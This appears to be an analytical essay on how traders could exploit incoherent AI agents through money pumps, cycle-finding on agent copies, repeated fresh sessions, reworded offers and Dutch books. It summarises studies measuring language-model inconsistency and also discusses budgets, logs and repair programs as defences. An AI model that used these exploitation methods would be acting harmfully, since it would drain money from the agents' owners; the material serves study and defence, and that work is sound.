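A trader without a map of the agent's preferences can look for a cycle in live trading at little cost, since a refusal costs nothing and each accepted swap earns 1. But the trader doesn't know which goods to try. Twenty goods make 1,140 possible sets of three, and the agent swaps only for goods it likes better, so trading may end at a favourite good before the trader reaches a cycle. A trader with a copy of the agent can start the copy with any good, find a cycle, and then sell the real agent one of the goods in it. The largest models in *Utility Engineering*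 had cycles less than 1% of the time, but even a 1% rate would give about 11 cycles among 1,140 sets, and the trader needs only one that the agent will pay to complete.

Mapping costs the agent 20 on every purchase, so the comparison also depends on how often it buys. An agent that bought the item once a month would lose 240 a year to mapping, as much as in 80 rounds of the pump.

Incoherence can also raise the price of the item itself. Suppose the agent will pay up to 100 for the item under a plain description and up to 115 under a flattering one, although the item is worth 100 to the user. A seller who has tested both descriptions on a copy of the agent will use the flattering one and charge 115. A single trade leaves the user 15 worse off than buying nothing.

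### Repeating the pump on an agent without memory

A person who had paid three times to end up with the same item would probably notice, but an agent that starts each session afresh can't, because the only trace of the earlier rounds is a smaller balance. The trader can end each session after one round and open another, in which the agent again holds A and prefers C. Resetting a copy of the agent restores everything about it, including any pretend money, whereas a new session with the real agent clears its memory but doesn't return the owner's money. If the owner gave it 300, the money is gone after a hundred sessions.

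A budget caps the loss if it covers all sessions. A budget of 30 a month stops the pump after ten rounds each month, though the owner can still lose 360 a year. A limit of 3 per session doesn't cap the total loss, because the trader can always open another session.

A log kept outside the agent can show that the agent holds the same goods as last week but has less money. The agent can also use the log to refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up. If several copies of the agent spend the same owner's money, they need a shared log. Otherwise, the trader can run one round with each copy. Limiting the number of trades slows the pump but doesn't expose it. At one swap a week, the agent still loses 52 a year. The limit also blocks exchanges that the owner would have wanted.

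Transaction costs stop the pump only if they are higher than the fee the agent will pay. A trader who charges 1 per swap and spends 1.20 on shipping loses money. If shipping costs 0.80, the trader makes only 0.20, but the agent still loses 1. Swapping software licences or event tickets costs almost nothing, so transaction costs give the agent little protection there.

None of these controls recovers the 20 that the agent loses to mapping. A single purchase at 100 fits within an ordinary budget, appears once in the log and looks like any other sale. An owner can therefore limit the damage from a money pump without making the agent coherent, but needs some other protection against a seller who knows the valuation.

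### How much is an inconsistency worth?

The fee of 1 per swap is an assumption, and a real agent might lose much more or much less through its inconsistencies. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) introduced an index of how much a trader could extract from an inconsistent human shopper, as a share of what the shopper spends.

Suppose a household buys 6 packs of coffee and 4 of tea in a week when coffee costs 4 a pack and tea costs 3, spending 36. The next week the two prices are reversed, and the household buys 4 packs of coffee and 6 of tea, again for 36. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only 34. The household chose each basket when the other was cheaper, which no stable preference can explain if it always wants more of both goods. A trader could buy each basket in the week it costs 34 and sell it to the household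 in the week it costs 36. The trader would make 4 on sales of 72, so the money pump index is about 5.6%.

In general, if the household buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, the trader's profit is

p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x),

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. The index divides this by the household's total spending on the two baskets. For a longer cycle, the trader's profit is the sum of the corresponding differences at each step.

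Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of supermarket records (1991–1993) from 494 households in an American city. Of these households, 396 made inconsistent choices, but the index was typically only about 6% of food spending. That is about $12.80 a month for a household with the average food bill of $213. According to the paper's statistical test, errors in the recorded prices could explain inconsistencies this large, but the test is biased towards that conclusion.

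The trader in this calculation is hypothetical, and the index covers one pass through each cycle. An agent as inconsistent as a typical household in the study would lose about 6 per pass for every 100 it spent. That is less than a third of the 20 it loses to mapping, but over four passes it would lose about 24.

How incoherent an agent's choices look can depend on the measure. An older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, is based on how much wasted spending an observer must tolerate to break a cycle of preferences at the comparison where it breaks most easily. Echenique and colleagues construct three choices that are almost perfectly consistent by that standard, although a trader could take nearly everything the consumer spends on them. Even a trader with a complete record of an agent's choices may not find the most profitable cycle, because a household with 26 observations has about 4.4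 × 10²⁵ possible cycles to check.

#### A limit on sure losses from changing predictions

An agent's probabilities can be coherent today and still conflict with the ones it will have tomorrow. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, worked out how much a bookmaker can take from such an agent for certain. Let D be the total variation distance between the agent's current predictions and the average of the predictions it expects to make after an update. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. The bookmaker can take at most

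D/(1 + D)

of the agent's wealth, which is about 9% if D is 0.1.

Suppose the agent has 110 and gives rain a probability of 0.6. Once it has heard the forecast, it will change this to either 0.8 or 0.2, which it considers equally likely. The average is 0.5, so D is 0.1. The bookmaker makes three trades with it, each at a price the agent considers fair:

1. Before the forecast, the agent buys a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, for 60.
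2. Also before the forecast, the agent sells the bookmaker a promise to pay whatever it will then consider a rain ticket worth. This will be 80 or 20, so the agent accepts 50 for the promise.
3. After the forecast, the agent pays the 80 or 20 it owes, and sells the bookmaker a rain ticket for the same amount.

The agent has now bought one rain ticket and sold another, so it ends with 100 whether or not it rains. It has lost 10 of its 110, or 9.1%. The bookmaker can't use bigger stakes, because the agent must always be able to cover the most it could owe on the tickets it has sold. After the third trade it has 100 and could owe 100 on the rain ticket it sold, and the ticket it holds doesn't count as cover. If the agent didn't need this cover, its losses would grow without limit as the stakes grew.

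Even if D is 1, its highest possible value, the bookmaker can take only half the agent's wealth. But the bound applies to a single update. An agent that forgot each loss and accepted the same bets with its remaining money would lose 49% of its wealth in seven rounds.

A bookmaker could estimate D by giving copies of the agent invented forecasts, each as often as the agent expects to see it. Reason and colleagues measure incoherence in a similar way. They draw hypothetical data from a model's own predictions, update the model on those data and compare the average new prediction with the old one. They tested statistical models, not agents that trade, and found that a more accurate model can be less coherent. One model, TabPFN, made the best predictions on seven of eight datasets, but on the classification datasets it was at least ten times as incoherent as a generally less accurate method.

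### How incoherent are current models?

Language models contradict themselves far more often across separate conversations than within one. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of future events, such as election results and share prices. They used 30 sets of related questions, ten for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, a broader event should be at least as likely as a narrower one, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.

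When each question had its own chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions in a set were in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of sets and Gemma 4 31B in one set out of 30. The table shows some of Gemini's answers from separate chats. The last column shows the profit the bookmaker would be sure to make if Gemini were willing to trade tickets paying 100 at these probabilities.

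| Event | Probability | Related event | Probability | Sure profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | 50% | Someone else wins | 55% | 5 |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | 35% | It does not | 88% | 23 |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 60% | Russia controls at least 75% | 80% | At least 20 |
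| At least 1,000 people die in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 | 3% | The death toll reaches four figures | 10% | 7 |

The agent is therefore much less coherent when a trader opens a new session for each bet than when the trader makes all the offers in a single session. The failure rates don't show how much the trader would earn, because Filbry and colleagues counted every violation equally, whether the gap was one percentage point or the 23 in the table.

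#### The same question in another form

The form of a question can also change the price a model puts on a ticket. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, presented the same statements to small models as yes-or-no questions in Russian and as true-or-false questions in English. A trader who bought a ticket in one form and sold it in the other would have made a sure profit averaging 0.151 per unit staked against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.064 against one with 7 billion. On a pair of tickets paying 100 each, those profits are about 30 and 13.

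Dragonevskiy found this pattern only after the planned test had found little incoherence within a single form of question. The median sure profit in that test ranged from 0.000 to 0.024 across the four models. Some of this apparent coherence came from overconfidence. The 7-billion-parameter model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for most statements, and such answers can be perfectly consistent with each other but wrong. It was inconsistent between the two forms mostly when comparing mountain heights and river lengths, where it was unsure of the facts.

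The paper also explains how ordinary training could produce this kind of inconsistency. Suppose half the writers of a model's training texts assert a statement and half deny it. In one writing style, 60% of the texts come from writers who assert it, and in another style 40% do. A model that predicts these texts perfectly assigns the statement a probability of 0.6 in the first style and 0.4 in the second. A trader can sell the model a ticket at 60 and buy one from it at 40, for a sure profit of 20. More data of the same kind won't close the gap, because the model's predictions are already correct for each style.

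Training a model against a trader can reduce its losses from incoherence. When Dragonevskiy penalised the smallest model for the profit a trader could make from its answers, the average profit between the two forms fell to 0.041, compared with 0.116 after training on the task alone, with no loss of accuracy.

#### Systems with several components

A system that divides a question among several models can be incoherent even if each model is coherent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes four specialist models that each estimated the probability that the largest public share offering by an American AI start-up in 2026 would come from a particular sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the probabilities added up to 2.50. A bookmaker who sold the system a ticket paying 100 on each sector, priced at these probabilities, would collect 250 and pay out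 100.

Kotawala then corrected each model's own answers to make them coherent, and assembled 1,876 sets of answers by assigning each question at random to one of four models. The combined answers were incoherent in 94% of the sets in which exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, and in 33% to 66% of the sets for other logical relations. With a stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the rate for sets with exactly one true outcome was 97.8%, but the average inconsistency was 39% smaller. For a question with four outcomes, this corresponds to the gap between the total price of the tickets and the 100 they pay shrinking from roughly 24 to 14.

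Differences of opinion between models accounted for only part of the inconsistency. When the same model answered each question in a separate run, between 22% and 60% of the inconsistency remained, depending on the logical relation.

A program that knows how the questions are related can easily repair such errors. If the probabilities of the four sectors add up to more than 1, the program can lower them all by the same amount until they total 1. Kotawala found that this took about a millisecond and required no further calls to a model. Asking another language model to reconcile the answers worked less well, leaving a substantial inconsistency in 15% of cases. But the program has to know that the four sectors cover every possibility, which may not be obvious in an agent's ordinary work.

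Kotawala also calculated what the inconsistencies would have cost a bettor on questions whose answers are now known. The bettor divided a stake among the outcomes in proportion to the system's probabilities. Correcting the probabilities first would have raised the payoff by about 12% per bet (0.115 nats, a logarithmic measure). The gain was less than 1% (0.006 nats) for bettors whose own rules already removed the inconsistencies. These losses come from dividing the stake badly, not from a trader exploiting the errors.

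#### Choices between options

Tests of choices, rather than stated probabilities, also find inconsistencies. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with questions based on the axioms behind expected-utility theory. To test completeness, the researchers asked each question twice with the options in a different order, and counted a changed choice as a violation. To test transitivity, they looked for cycles in the model's preferences among three options. A third test varied the odds in a gamble to see whether the model switched from the gamble to a sure sum only once. A fourth added the same extra gamble to both options, which shouldn't change the choice.

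Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. Prompts telling a model to act as if it felt fear or anger lowered compliance slightly.

Some of these failures are easier to exploit than others. If an agent always picks the option listed first and will pay a small fee for it, a trader can swap A for B and B for A indefinitely by listing the new item first each time. An agent that prefers a sure sum at one set of odds and the gamble at the next may be inconsistent, but there may be no sequence of trades that profits from it. Tak and colleagues measured how often models complied with the axioms, but not how much they would lose by violating them.

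#### From inconsistent answers to lost money

None of these studies took money from a model in a real trade. Filbry and colleagues counted inconsistent probabilities, Dragonevskiy and Kotawala calculated what such inconsistencies would be worth, and Tak and colleagues used hypothetical choices. All the models were older or smaller than today's leading ones.

A model that gives inconsistent probabilities won't necessarily pay inconsistent prices. If Gemini priced bets by Hedden's rule, it would pay about 28 and 72 for the two tickets on a Chinese blockade, leaving the bookmaker no profit.

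The real agent might also refuse the second ticket if it saw both in one session, have a spending limit, or need its user's approval. So although the studies make it likely that many models have inconsistencies a trader could look for, they don't show how much money a trader could collect.

### Buyers whose mistakes shape the market

Simulated shopping comes closer to measuring that cost. In Ning's simulated subscription market, each seller could set a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8. It could state its fees directly, reorder the clauses, or use annual or per-100-unit figures that the buyer had to convert. The wording never changed what the buyer would pay, so a buyer that compared exact totals would ignore it, and sellers would have no reason to pay slightly more for a complicated version.

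The table covers the four buyers in the main experiment, all built on the small model Qwen3-8B. Its last two columns give the lowest consumer surplus consistent with the sellers' incentives, and the sellers' combined profit in that case.

| Buyer | Picks a best offer from a fixed menu | Buyer's surplus after sellers adapt | Sellers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the contracts, short reasoning | 32.99% | −31.00 | 89.75 |
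| Reads the contracts, longer reasoning | 57.92% | −1.12 | 53.29 |
| Uses a calculator | 84.00% | 32.92 | 49.43 |
| Sees verified totals | 68.57% | 53.06 | 34.92 |

The buyer with the shortest reasoning ended up much worse off than if it had not traded, because it often accepted contracts that cost more than the service was worth to it. The sellers profited when the buyer misjudged their offers, and they didn't need to know which calculation had gone wrong. This wasn't a money pump, since the sellers neither led the buyer through a cycle of trades nor guaranteed a loss on each sale.

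More accurate buyers did much better, but the calculator buyer still made mistakes that sellers could profit from. In one case the true totals were 166.80 and 288, but the buyer left out charges and got 129 and 162. It then chose an offer worth 60 to it instead of one worth 121.20. When Ning held the rival seller's price and wording fixed, a seller with a markup of 4 earned 17.73 from the calculator buyer when its offer was worded directly and 28.23 when the clauses were reordered.

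Sellers facing the buyer with verified totals did best with no markup, which is why that buyer ended up better off even though it picked worse offers from a fixed menu. Ning also fixed the sellers' strategies using 32 scenarios and tried them on 16 new ones, where the buyer with verified totals gained 25.51 more than the calculator buyer. But that advantage wasn't consistent when Ning recalculated the strategies for each new sample of scenarios, so the more accurate buyer didn't clearly gain or lose from its accuracy once sellers adapted.
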